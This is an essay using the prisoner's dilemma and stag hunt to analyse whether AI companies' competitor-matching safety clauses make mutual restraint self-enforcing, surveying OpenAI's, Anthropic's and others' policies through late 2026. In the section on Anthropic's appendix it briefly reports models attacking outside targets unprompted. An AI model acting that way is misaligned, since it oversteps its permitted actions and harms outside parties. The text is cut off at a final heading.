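# Competitor-matching safety clauses: can they turn a prisoner's dilemma between AI developers into a stag hunt?

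## Two games and what makes a promise self-enforcing

A competitor-matching safety clause, or matching clause, is a public statement by an AI company that its safeguards will depend on what its rivals do about theirs. Suppose two companies are each building a powerful model, and each can either keep a safeguard that delays its product by some months or drop it and ship sooner. Both would rather that they both keep the safeguard than that they both drop it. But neither wants to wait while the other ships, and each may be tempted to ship while the other waits. Now suppose one company announces that it will keep its safeguard for as long as the other does. Whether this gives the other a reason to keep its own depends on what each company would gain or lose in each of the four possible outcomes. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, has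 two standard models of this situation, the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, and the answer differs between them.

A safety framework is a company's published protocol for keeping the risks of its most advanced models acceptable, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, which evaluates such models. A safeguard is any protective measure that a framework prescribes, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with a biological weapon, or security against theft of the model.

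### The prisoner's dilemma

A company shows restraint when it keeps its safeguards and accepts the delay, and it races when it drops them for speed. Its payoff is T (the "temptation") if it races alone, R (the "reward") if both companies show restraint, P (the "punishment") if both race, and S (the "sucker's payoff") if it shows restraint while the other races. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if T > R > P > S. This section uses T=5, R=3, P=1 and S=0. These payoffs stand for whatever the company cares about, including its share of any disaster. The values were chosen for easy arithmetic, and nobody has measured them. In each cell, the company's own payoff comes first and its rival's second.

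| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival restrains itself | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company restrains itself** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Company races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the rival restrains itself, the company gets 5 by racing and 3 by restraining itself. If the rival races, the company gets 1 by racing and 0 by restraining itself. The company therefore does better by racing whatever the rival does. The rival can reason the same way, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who are usually credited with discovering the game, had two colleagues at the RAND Corporation play it a hundred times in a row in 1950. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) recounts that the mathematician Albert Tucker later came up with the story of two prisoners tempted to confess.

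An equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone. The only one in the table is joint racing. If both companies show restraint, either can raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by racing. If only one races, the other can raise its payoff from 0 to 1 by racing too. If both race, a company that switches to restraint lowers its payoff from 1 to 0.

Trust does not make restraint the better choice here. If q is the probability that the rival restrains itself, restraint is worth 3q on average and racing is worth 5q + (1 − q), or 1 + 4q. Racing is therefore better by 1 + q. This margin rises from 1 for a company that is sure its rival will race to 2 for one that is sure its rival will hold back, so reassurance about the rival makes racing more attractive. Any four payoffs in the same order would also lead both companies to race.

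### The stag hunt

The other game comes from a story in Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*. A group of men are hunting a deer, and each knows that he must stay at his post if they are to catch it. A hare runs past one of them, and he chases it without a thought for the others. In *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms (2004) points out that Rousseau doesn't say how much a hare is worth compared with a share of the deer, how likely the hunt is to succeed if everyone stays put, or whether a second hunter might also run off. The usual assumptions are that a share of the deer is worth more than a hare, and that one man can catch a hare alone but not the deer.

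For the two companies, take R=4, T=3, P=2 and S=0.

| Stag hunt | Rival restrains itself | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company restrains itself** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Company races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

R now exceeds T, so a company whose rival keeps its safeguards gets 4 by keeping its own and only 3 by dropping them, perhaps because it would share in the damage if its hurried model went wrong. If the rival races, the company still does better by racing too, getting 2 instead of 0. The company's best choice therefore depends on what its rival does, which wasn't true in the prisoner's dilemma.

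This game has two equilibria. At joint restraint, a company that switches to racing drops from 4 to 3. At joint racing, a company that switches to restraint drops from 2 to 0. (There is a third, in which each company restrains itself at random with probability 2/3, but nothing below turns on it.)

Amartya Sen (1967), in *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount*, drew the same contrast for large groups, in work on how much a society should save for the future. Sen called the many-person prisoner's dilemma the "isolation paradox". He used "assurance problem" for the variant in which cooperating becomes the best choice once everyone else cooperates. The stag hunt is often called the assurance game because each party needs assurance that the others will cooperate. The economist Peter Hammond (2008), in *Isolation, Assurance and Rules*, remarks that anyone concerned for the general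 good should want to turn an isolation paradox into an assurance problem, in the hope of reaching the outcome everybody prefers. Hammond considers doing this by changing what the players value or what they believe about one another. A matching clause would be another way to attempt it, by tying what one company does to what the other does.

The two games also differ when the companies choose in turn and the second can see what the first has done. In the prisoner's dilemma, both still race. The second company races whatever the first does, getting 5 if the first has restrained itself and 1 if it has not, and the first company races because it foresees this. In the stag hunt, the second company restrains itself if the first has done so, because 4 beats 3. The first company can count on that, so it restrains itself and both get 4. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that rational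 players should have no difficulty with a stag hunt played in this order. The difficulty arises when each company has to commit before it can see what the other is doing, which is often the case for companies that train models in secret.

### Two ways of choosing between the equilibria

Joint restraint gives each company 4 and joint racing gives each 2. Joint restraint is therefore payoff-dominant, meaning that it is better for every player than the other equilibrium, joint racing. But a company that restrains itself gets 0 if its rival races, while a company that races gets at least 2 whatever its rival does.

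How good must the odds be? With q again as the probability that the rival restrains itself, restraint is worth 4q and racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + q. The two are equal when 3q = 2, that is, when q is 2/3. Below that figure racing is the better choice and above it restraint is. This threshold is the critical belief, written q*, and for any stag hunt

q* = (P − S) / [(P − S) + (R − T)].

P − S is what a company loses by restraining itself when the rival races, which is 2 in this case. R − T is what it loses by racing when the rival restrains itself, which is 1. The first loss is twice the second, so a company will restrain itself only if it thinks the rival is at least twice as likely to restrain itself as to race.

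A company with no idea what its rival will do might treat the two possibilities as equally likely. Restraint then has an expected payoff of 2 and racing 2.5, so the company should race. In a symmetric two-player game, the equilibrium whose action is the better choice at even odds is called risk-dominant, and here that is joint racing. Racing is risk-dominant whenever T + P is greater than R + S, and here 3 + 2 is greater than 4 + 0. An even more cautious rule is to compare only the worst outcomes of each choice. This rule favours racing in every stag hunt, because S is always the lowest payoff. But it suits games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In a stag hunt the rival may be happy to see the company do well, so planning as if the rival were out to do harm makes little sense.

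In 1988, the economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed a theory meant to pick out a single solution for every game. When payoff dominance and risk dominance conflict, as they do here, Harsanyi and Selten put payoff dominance first, on the ground that rational players can rely on one another to be collectively rational. The game theorist Eric van Damme works through a stag hunt with these same four payoffs in *Strategic equilibrium* (2002). He does not find their arguments compelling, and notes that Harsanyi and Selten admit as much in the postscript to their book, where they grant that players cannot in general be expected to settle on the better equilibrium unless a preference for it is already part of what the players mean by rationality. That condition comes close to assuming the answer. Risk dominance needs no such assumption, because it depends only on what is best for one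 player who is unsure what the other will do.

These results depend on the size of the payoffs, whereas the argument for racing in the prisoner's dilemma depends only on their order. Suppose that restraint alone paid 1.5 instead of 0, say because customers or regulators rewarded the careful company. The loss from showing restraint while the other company races would shrink from 2 to 0.5, and the critical belief would fall from 2/3 to 1/3. Joint restraint would then be risk-dominant as well as payoff-dominant. Raising the reward for joint restraint from 4 to 6 would also make it risk-dominant, with a critical belief of 2/5. In both cases the game is a stag hunt before and after the change, with the same two equilibria. We therefore learn rather little from knowing that a race is a stag hunt unless we also know how much a company loses when it shows restraint and its rival does not.

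Mutual restraint is harder to sustain with more rivals. David Hume observed that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they own in common, because each can easily know the other's mind, while a thousand people could hardly manage it. In the stag hunt example, if one racing rival does as much harm to a restrained company as all of them racing would, the company must be two-thirds confident that every rival will hold back. If the rivals decide independently, it must be about 82 per cent sure of each when there are two, and about 90 per cent sure of each when there are four. Their conduct is also hard to observe. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update*, which summarises part of the International AI Safety Report, describes the commitments in companies' safety frameworks as difficult to verify from outside.

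### What "self-enforcing" means

A promise is self-enforcing if the parties keep it without a court or regulator to make them, because each does best by keeping it as long as the others do. A promise of mutual restraint between two companies is not self-enforcing in the prisoner's dilemma, because either company would gain 2 by breaking it while the other kept it. It is self-enforcing in the stag hunt, where a company that broke it while the other kept it would lose 1.

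A self-enforcing outcome has to be an equilibrium, but van Damme stresses that this is not enough, because some equilibria rest on threats that no sensible player would carry out. For example, a company might threaten to release its model publicly if its rival drops a safeguard, which would ruin them both. If the rival believed the threat, it would keep the safeguard and the company would never have to act. This is an equilibrium, since neither could gain by changing its plans alone. But if the rival did drop the safeguard, the company would have no reason to ruin itself, so a rival that foresaw this would not be deterred. A threat to answer racing with racing is much easier to believe, because a company whose rival races does better by racing too. It gets 1 instead of 0 in the prisoner's dilemma and 2 instead of 0 in the stag hunt.

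Joint racing is also self-enforcing in both games. If two companies in the stag hunt expect each other to race, both will race, and neither could have done better by holding back alone, although both would have been better off if both had held back. Showing that restraint is an equilibrium therefore shows that it could last once the companies reached it, but not that they will reach it.

In the laboratory studies that Skyrms describes, hunting stag was the most common choice in the first round, even when it was the risky one, so people do not start with a habit of playing safe. When members of a group then played repeatedly in random pairs, some groups ended with everyone hunting stag and others with everyone hunting hare, depending on how many had started out hunting each. Even when one equilibrium is both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant, people do not reliably find it. *Why Do Experimental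 Subjects Choose an Equilibrium* reports an experiment in which only half of the subjects chose the strategy that belonged to such an equilibrium. The subjects played for small stakes, and a company's board may deliberate for longer, but its members would face the same uncertainty about what the other side will do. For two racing companies to become two restrained ones, each has to change its mind about the other, and Skyrms notes that game theory based on rational choice, as usually conceived, does not explain how or why that would happen.

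## What AI companies have promised to do if rivals drop their safeguards

Several AI companies have written policies that make their safeguards depend on those of their rivals. Some of these policies include a permission to lower, which lets the company weaken its safeguards once a rival has weakened or omitted its own. Anthropic has accepted a duty to hold, which requires it to keep strong safeguards, or delay, when it has good evidence that its rivals keep theirs.

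Permission to lower safeguards matters when the rival races, because in both games the company then does better by racing too. A duty to keep safeguards matters when the rival restrains itself. That duty makes the company give up a gain of 2 from racing in the prisoner's dilemma, but nothing in the stag hunt.

### Permission to lower

The first version of OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, came out in 2023 and made no allowance for what rivals did. In April 2025 OpenAI published a second version with a section on "marginal risk", the risk that a model adds to some baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, points out that many baselines are possible, such as the world as it was in 2023 or the company's own previous model. OpenAI chose a competitor's model as its baseline.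 If another developer releases a model whose dangerous capabilities reach the level OpenAI calls High or Critical, without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce the safeguards it requires for its own models.

OpenAI attached four conditions to the clause. It must first confirm that the risk has changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim. OpenAI itself decides whether it has met these conditions, and the word "meaningfully" gives it considerable discretion. The last condition sets a loose floor, since OpenAI could lower its safeguards almost to the level of its least careful rival's but not below it. OpenAI's stated reason for the clause is that once another developer has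 released a dangerous model without safeguards, OpenAI's own safeguards can do less to reduce the total danger.

Anthropic had a similar provision until February 2026. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, but only in consultation with governments. In October 2024, Anthropic widened the provision to say that it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. It reasoned that this would add little risk. In that case, it would also press the US government to regulate.

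Google DeepMind went further in February 2025, when it wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones. It deleted that line in September 2025 but kept a narrower provision that lets it adjust the security around a model if the model is not meaningfully more capable than publicly available models with weaker security.

Meta, Microsoft and Amazon make the comparison earlier, when they decide how dangerous a model is. Meta treats a model as "critical" only if the catastrophe would not occur without that particular model. Microsoft considers how much a model adds to what people can already do with other tools, including open-weights models, which anyone can download and run. Amazon asks whether a model gives material help beyond public research and existing tools, which may or may not include other companies' models. If a rival has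 already released a model that gives the same help, a company with a test like this may conclude that its own model never reached the level that requires strong safeguards. It would then have nothing to lower and no adjustment to announce.

The provisions above are as of October 2025, when thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks. Williams and colleagues counted at least six of these organisations, the companies above, that explicitly or implicitly measured their risks against competitors' models. To use a clause that permits weaker safeguards as intended, a company would have to establish that a rival's model has crossed a threshold, that the rival's safeguards are weaker than its own, and that lowering its own would add little to the total risk. None of the frameworks explained how to do any of this. Companies can find it hard to tell whether even their own models have crossed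 a threshold. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards before it had worked out whether the model needed them. Williams and colleagues fear that competitor-matching clauses could erode safety standards across the industry.

European law may restrict competitor-matching clauses too. On one reading, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI seems to let a company compare its security with that of open models, but is less clear about whether the company may do the same for its other safeguards.

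OpenAI has been rewriting its framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported the decision in August, after a model named Astra had come close to the Critical level for cyberattacks. The April 2025 framework still applied on 1 September, when OpenAI linked to it in *Path to Astra* and announced that Astra was its first model to reach that level. Later that month, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI said that it was working on a framework for its new training practices, which include "safety cases" (structured arguments from evidence about the risks of a training run). It is unclear whether the clause on rivals has survived, or will survive, the revision.

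### Anthropic's duty to hold

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026. Until then, as GovAI recounts in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, it had committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025, the last version before the change, Anthropic could deploy or even store a model only if the model was still far enough from the danger thresholds, or if it had crossed one and the stricter safeguards were ready.

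Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) describes this older promise as made regardless of what other developers did. That is a little too strong, because the earlier policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal essay from inside the company, makes a similar point, saying that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones.

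Still, Anthropic is now free to go on when it cannot tell what its rivals are doing. The old policy required it to keep its safeguards or pause, unless it could point to a rival that was going ahead without them. The new one requires it to delay only if it has good evidence about its rivals.

Anthropic's reason was what it called a collective action problem. The total risk from AI depends on every developer. If one paused to build safeguards while the others went on without them, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. This amounts to arguing that S, the payoff for restraint alone, is low. S is the lowest payoff in both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, so we can't tell from this argument which game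 Anthropic thinks it is playing. That depends on whether it would rather race alone or share in joint restraint.

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company's own plans include keeping its existing protections against people seeking help with chemical or biological weapons, and logging all critical work on developing its AI. Its recommendations for the industry are more demanding. For example, a developer whose models can automate AI research should be able to argue convincingly that using or stealing them will not make any team, even one backed by a leading state, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations on its own.

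Appendix A of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, sets out three scenarios for when the company will still hold itself to similar safeguards. The company's changelog records no change to these scenarios since February.

The scenario "Anthropic in the lead" applies if Anthropic has developed, or will imminently develop, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic promises that in this scenario it will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. It depends on what rivals can build rather than on how they protect it, so strictly speaking it is not a matching clause.

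The clause "Competitors have strong safety measures" imposes a full duty to hold. It applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors who have a highly capable model, or soon will, can argue convincingly that they have contained the risk. Anthropic must then match or exceed their overall risk reduction, as far as it can assess it, and delay until it can do so. Because the condition covers all such competitors, each additional one makes it harder to meet. If Anthropic cannot assess the safeguards of even one, the duty does not apply.

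Under "General upleveling", Anthropic promises a significant effort to catch up if it has strong evidence that a competitor has adopted a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. This effort would not necessarily include a delay.

So the appendix requires no delay when Anthropic is in a close race with a careless or secretive rival. Anthropic concedes it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies, and says it will use its best judgement. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in cases the appendix does not cover. When it issued version 3.1 in April, Anthropic said it had always been free to pause whenever it saw fit and was only making this clearer.

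The new policy also keeps something like the old permission to lower safeguards, as a procedure. Anthropic may judge that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry and still go ahead, partly because rivals' systems pose much of that risk anyway. It must then explain in its regular Risk Report how its capabilities and safeguards compare with its competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy ordinarily approve these reports. When the comparison with rivals plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must also approve the report.

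### Whether the appendix is in force

The two scenarios that can require a delay concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as models that cross its threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic's models meet the threshold if they can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. They also meet it if AI progress doubles in pace, so that one year brings two years' worth of progress at the baseline rate. For example, a baseline gain of ninefold a year would become 81-fold. It must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to accelerate further. Anthropic can count a doubling it expects as well as one it has observed.

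On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors, in an amended prospectus for its stock market listing, that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it was relying on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. In documentation dated the previous day for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold.

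It is unclear whether this puts Appendix A into effect. The policy defines "highly capable" for individual models, and Anthropic does not think that Mythos 5.2 qualifies. But the scenario for a company in the lead also covers a model that Anthropic "will imminently develop", and Anthropic says it met the threshold because of what it expects from future models. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether those models are imminent because, as Zinner notes, the prospectus does not specify which models Anthropic has in mind or when it expects them.

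Anthropic does not appear to have said publicly which scenario, if any, it believes is the case. It told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold and would publish more. I can only guess from outside, but its chief executive has given reasons to doubt both of the scenarios that can require a delay.

 

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote in September that AI had begun to speed up its own development across the industry, which makes it hard to have clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. He also wrote that OpenAI's models had attacked outside targets without being asked to, and that similar but less severe incidents had happened at other companies, including Anthropic. This falls short of strong evidence that every leading competitor has contained the risk. If neither scenario holds, Anthropic can meet its threshold without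 Appendix A requiring any delay. "General upleveling" applies either way, because it does not depend on the threshold.

The threshold is also hard to apply. In August Anthropic reported that AI progress had sped up by a factor of less than 2. METR saw the unredacted report and, according to Zinner, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's figures. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. A rival trying to work out whether Anthropic's duty applies would have much less information.

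### Offers to slow down together

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also said they were willing to join a common slowdown. This is weaker than a duty to hold, because a company that offers to join an agreement does not have to do anything until one exists.

On 4 June the Anthropic Institute, part of the company, warned in a report called *When AI Builds Itself* that AI systems might be able to design and train their own successors within two years. According to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), the report called on the major laboratories to slow down or temporarily pause their most advanced research. Anthropic offered to slow down if others verifiably did the same.

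In July, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter on pacing AI development, which both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The signatories wrote that the world lacked the technical and governance tools to pace progress deliberately and, according to Fortune (2026), asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. By endorsing the letter, the companies supported developing these tools but did not promise any restraint of their own. Around the same time, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that developers might have to pace AI so that society could adapt (quoted in Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

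Amodei's September essay divided the task into three steps. Anthropic committed to taking the first unilaterally, by giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to its employees' so that they could check whether it kept its safety commitments. The second step, common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, would need the cooperation of the other companies in democratic countries. Amodei noted that some forms of coordination among them are legally difficult and would require government support. The third step would need agreement with authoritarian governments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the October prospectus that Anthropic would not go beyond the first step on its own.

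A month later, Anthropic went a little further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but he announced some voluntary steps that did not depend on what rivals did. Anthropic would delay the initial training of its next model by six weeks, and would experiment with waiting 14 days before using a new model to help develop later ones. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since other research would continue in the meantime. The waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout the coming acceleration.

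On the same day, 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The Next Web reported that the limits would change over time, and that a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI had already written in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that pacing would require both collective action among the leading laboratories and government intervention. OpenAI's clause of April 2025 gives it a reason to lower its safeguards if a rival is careless, whereas the proposed agreement would require each company to strengthen its safeguards before going further.

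### Use of the clauses so far

No company is publicly known to have invoked any of these clauses. This is stronger evidence that a clause has gone unused in OpenAI's case, because OpenAI promised to acknowledge any adjustment publicly. Meta, Microsoft or Amazon could take a rival's model into account in an internal assessment and leave little trace. Anthropic wrote in February and again in July that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while others continue, had not yet arisen. Its training delay in November does not count as a use of Appendix A either, since Amodei presented the delay as voluntary and the appendix would have made it compulsory.

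The table sets out the main clauses and the November proposal.

| Text | Trigger | Burden of proof | Promised action |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | OpenAI confirms that the risk has changed and judges that lowering its safeguards adds no meaningful risk | It may lower its safeguards, but must say so publicly and stay more protective than the rival |
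| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | A rival passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic judges that the added risk is small | It may lower its safeguards, and presses for US regulation |
| Anthropic, Appendix A: in the lead | Anthropic has a highly capable model, or imminently will, and no competitor soon will | Clear evidence about competitors' progress | It delays until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk, or loses its lead |
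| Anthropic, Appendix A: competitors have strong safety measures | All competitors with highly capable models, now or soon, can argue strongly that they have contained the risk | Strong evidence about every one of them | It matches or exceeds their reduction of risk, and delays until it can |
| Anthropic, Appendix A: general upleveling | A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Strong evidence about that safeguard | It makes a significant effort to catch up, without necessarily delaying |
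| Altman and Brockman's proposal, November 2026 | Laboratories agree on limits to AI ability | Each developer shows that its safeguards are adequate | It stays below each limit until it has done so |

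## The case that matching makes restraint self-enforcing

The argument for matching is that it shortens the advantage a company gets from dropping its safeguards. The company gains only while its rival holds back. If the rival soon drops its safeguards too, the gain is brief and both companies then race. If the gain is brief enough, the company does better to keep its safeguards, even if the two would otherwise be in a prisoner's dilemma. If the threat of matching works, companies don't have to carry it out. Supporters would therefore expect the clauses to go unused, as they have so far, though they would also go unused if they had no effect.

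Anthropic makes a cautious version of this argument in Appendix A, writing that commitments like its own may help avoid an inadvertent "race to the bottom" on safety, to the extent that other developers also prioritize safety and invest in showing that they do. The campaign group Stop the AI Race goes further. It wants the head of every major AI laboratory to commit publicly to pausing frontier development if every other major laboratory in the world credibly does the same. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, the writer Robin Sloan (2026) explains joining the group's July march in San Francisco partly by the clarity of this demand, which the companies could conceivably meet. Neither Anthropic nor the campaign works out the payoffs, but the prisoner's dilemma with T=5, R=3, P=1 and S=0 is enough to do so.

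### How matching changes the payoffs

Suppose each company chooses between two plans, matching and dropping. A matcher keeps its safeguards unless its rival drops its own, in which case it races too. A dropper races from the start. A matcher needs time to notice that its rival has dropped its safeguards and to respond, so the dropper races alone for a while. Let w, the unanswered share, be the fraction of the relevant period during which the dropper races alone. If the period is a year and the matcher takes three months to respond, w is 0.25.

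Two matchers never give each other a reason to race, so each gets R, or 3, throughout. Two droppers get P, or 1. A company that drops against a matcher gets T until the answer comes and P afterwards:

wT + (1 − w)P = 5w + (1 − w) = 1 + 4w.

The matcher on the other side gets S and then P:

wS + (1 − w)P = 1 − w.

Joint restraint is an equilibrium if a company facing a matcher gets at least as much by matching as by dropping, that is, if R ≥ wT + (1 − w)P. Subtracting P from both sides and dividing by T − P gives

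w ≤ (R − P) / (T − P).

Here the limit is 2/4, or one half, so a company loses by dropping its restraint if its competitors would take less than half the period to match it. The limit falls as T, the payoff from racing alone, grows. If T were 9 instead of 5, the limit would be one quarter.

At w = 0.25 the payoffs are as follows.

| With matching, w = 0.25 | Rival matches | Rival drops |
|---|---|---|
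| **Company matches** | 3, 3 | 0.75, 2 |
| **Company drops** | 2, 0.75 | 1, 1 |

This is a stag hunt. If its rival matches, a company gets 3 by matching and 2 by dropping; if its rival drops, it gets 0.75 by matching and 1 by dropping. Both companies dropping is therefore still an equilibrium, but matching is now the better choice for a company that sees more than a one-in-five chance that its rival will match.

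If matchers responded immediately (w = 0), a dropper would never race alone. Matching would yield 3 against a matcher and 1 against a dropper, while dropping would yield 1 against either, so matching would never do worse than dropping. When w is above one half, the prisoner's dilemma remains. At w = 0.6, for instance, dropping yields 3.4 against a matcher and 1 against a dropper, compared with 3 and 0.4 for matching.

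Matching also reduces what a company loses if it restrains itself while its rival races. In the original game, that company got 0 when it could have had 1 by racing too. At w = 0.25 it loses only a quarter as much, because it stops holding back once it sees that its rival is racing. Axios reports that American laboratories and policymakers fear a unilateral slowdown would cede the frontier to China. A matching company limits that danger by dropping its restraint if the other side does not slow down, though this helps only if it can still catch up.

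Anthropic's policy also suggests how joint restraint could be worth more than the table shows. The security it recommends for the most capable models must withstand the strongest plausible attackers, but developers all bound by a credible safety regime would not have to treat one another as threats. If needing less security raised R from 3 to 3.5, the limit on w would rise from one half to five eighths.

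### Threats, promises and the word "may"

A matching clause contains a threat to race if the rival races and a promise to hold back until then. The threat is easy to believe, because a company whose rival has dropped its safeguards does better by racing too.

The promise is harder to believe. A company whose rival is holding back gets 5 for as long as it races alone, and no court will make it give up that gain. It keeps the promise only because its rival would respond by racing too. Each company's threat gives the other a reason to keep its promise, so neither has to be trustworthy, but each must be able to see what the other is doing.

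The matching response need not last forever. A company that drops its restraint gains 2 in each period it races alone, getting 5 instead of 3, then loses 2 in each period both race, getting 1 instead of 3. Once the joint race has lasted as long as the head start, the company has no net gain from dropping restraint, and both could return to it. A limited response makes the threat even more believable, because an endless race would hurt the punishing company as much as the one it was punishing.

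OpenAI's clause says only that it "may" lower its safeguards, but this doesn't weaken the threat much, because a rival can be deterred without being certain that OpenAI would follow. At w = 0.25, the rival's payoff from dropping its safeguards is 2 if OpenAI follows and 5 if it never does. The average is below the 3 it gets from restraint as long as the chance of being followed is above two thirds. The rival might well put the chance that high, since racing is the better reply to racing. It might put the chance lower for a company known for caution, which would make that company's threat less effective. OpenAI's condition that it must stay more protective than the other developer also weakens the threat, because it rules out a complete match.

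The word "may" does not change OpenAI's promise to hold back, which is set out in the framework's ordinary requirements. The permission covers one situation, and those requirements still apply in every other. But OpenAI can rewrite them, and Anthropic can do the same with its own policy. Anthropic's board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company has to publish the new version only by the day it takes effect, so a rival might get no warning. If a company can withdraw a promise that quickly, the promise's credibility has to depend on what would happen after it was withdrawn.

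### Repeated play

Skyrms's presidential address to the American Philosophical Association, *The Stag Hunt* (2001), traces this way of sustaining a promise to Hobbes and Hume. Hobbes describes a character called the Foole, who thinks it can be reasonable to break an agreement when he gains by it. Hobbes replies that the Foole ignores the future, because people who know that somebody breaks agreements will not let him into theirs. Hume uses similar reasoning to explain why people cooperate: I do you a service because I expect you to return it in the hope of another.

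Skyrms makes the argument exact with a prisoner's dilemma that has payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1 and a 60 per cent chance of another round after each one. The players choose between always defecting and a "trigger" strategy, which cooperates until the other player defects and then retaliates. The game lasts two and a half rounds on average. Two trigger players each get 3 a round, or 7.5 in all. When a defector meets a trigger player, the defector gets 4 in the first round and 2 in each later one, or 7 in all, while the trigger player gets 1 and then 2 a round, or 4 in all. Two defectors get 5 each. Cooperation is now the best reply to cooperation (7.5 against 7) and defection the best reply to defection (5 against 4), so repetition has turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

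This is the matching game with time counted in rounds. The defector races alone for one round out of an expected two and a half, so w is 0.4, and dividing Skyrms's totals by 2.5 gives the same payoffs as the formulas above. The thresholds are also the same. Skyrms notes that the game remains a prisoner's dilemma if the chance of another round is below one half, which means w is above one half.

According to Skyrms, this replaces the prisoner's dilemma with a stag hunt but does not solve the problem of cooperation, because a player who expects the others to defect will still defect.

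The argument also requires that the companies not know when the period will end. Suppose that two companies know it will end after twelve months, and that each takes three months to respond if the other drops its safeguards. Either can keep its safeguards for nine months and drop them for the last three, when the other can't respond in time. Its average payoff is then 3.5, compared with 3 if it keeps them throughout. Its rival can anticipate this and drop its own safeguards a little earlier, and repeating this reasoning leads both companies to drop them on the first day. Skyrms avoids the problem by keeping the chance of another round constant, so that no round is known to be the last. AI companies may still face it if they come to believe that one particular model will settle the race, because the months before its release would then be much like a last round.

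*Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems*, an online essay, accepts that most real prisoner's dilemmas are repeated, but argues that repeated games have many equilibria and that different players prefer different ones. The players may fail to settle on any, or may make choices that hurt them now to influence what the others do later. Two AI companies could both want mutual restraint and still disagree about which safeguards it should include, each preferring those that burden it least. Anthropic expects such disagreement. It warns that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment, and would rather have third parties decide whose arguments are adequate.

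### Commitments that bind

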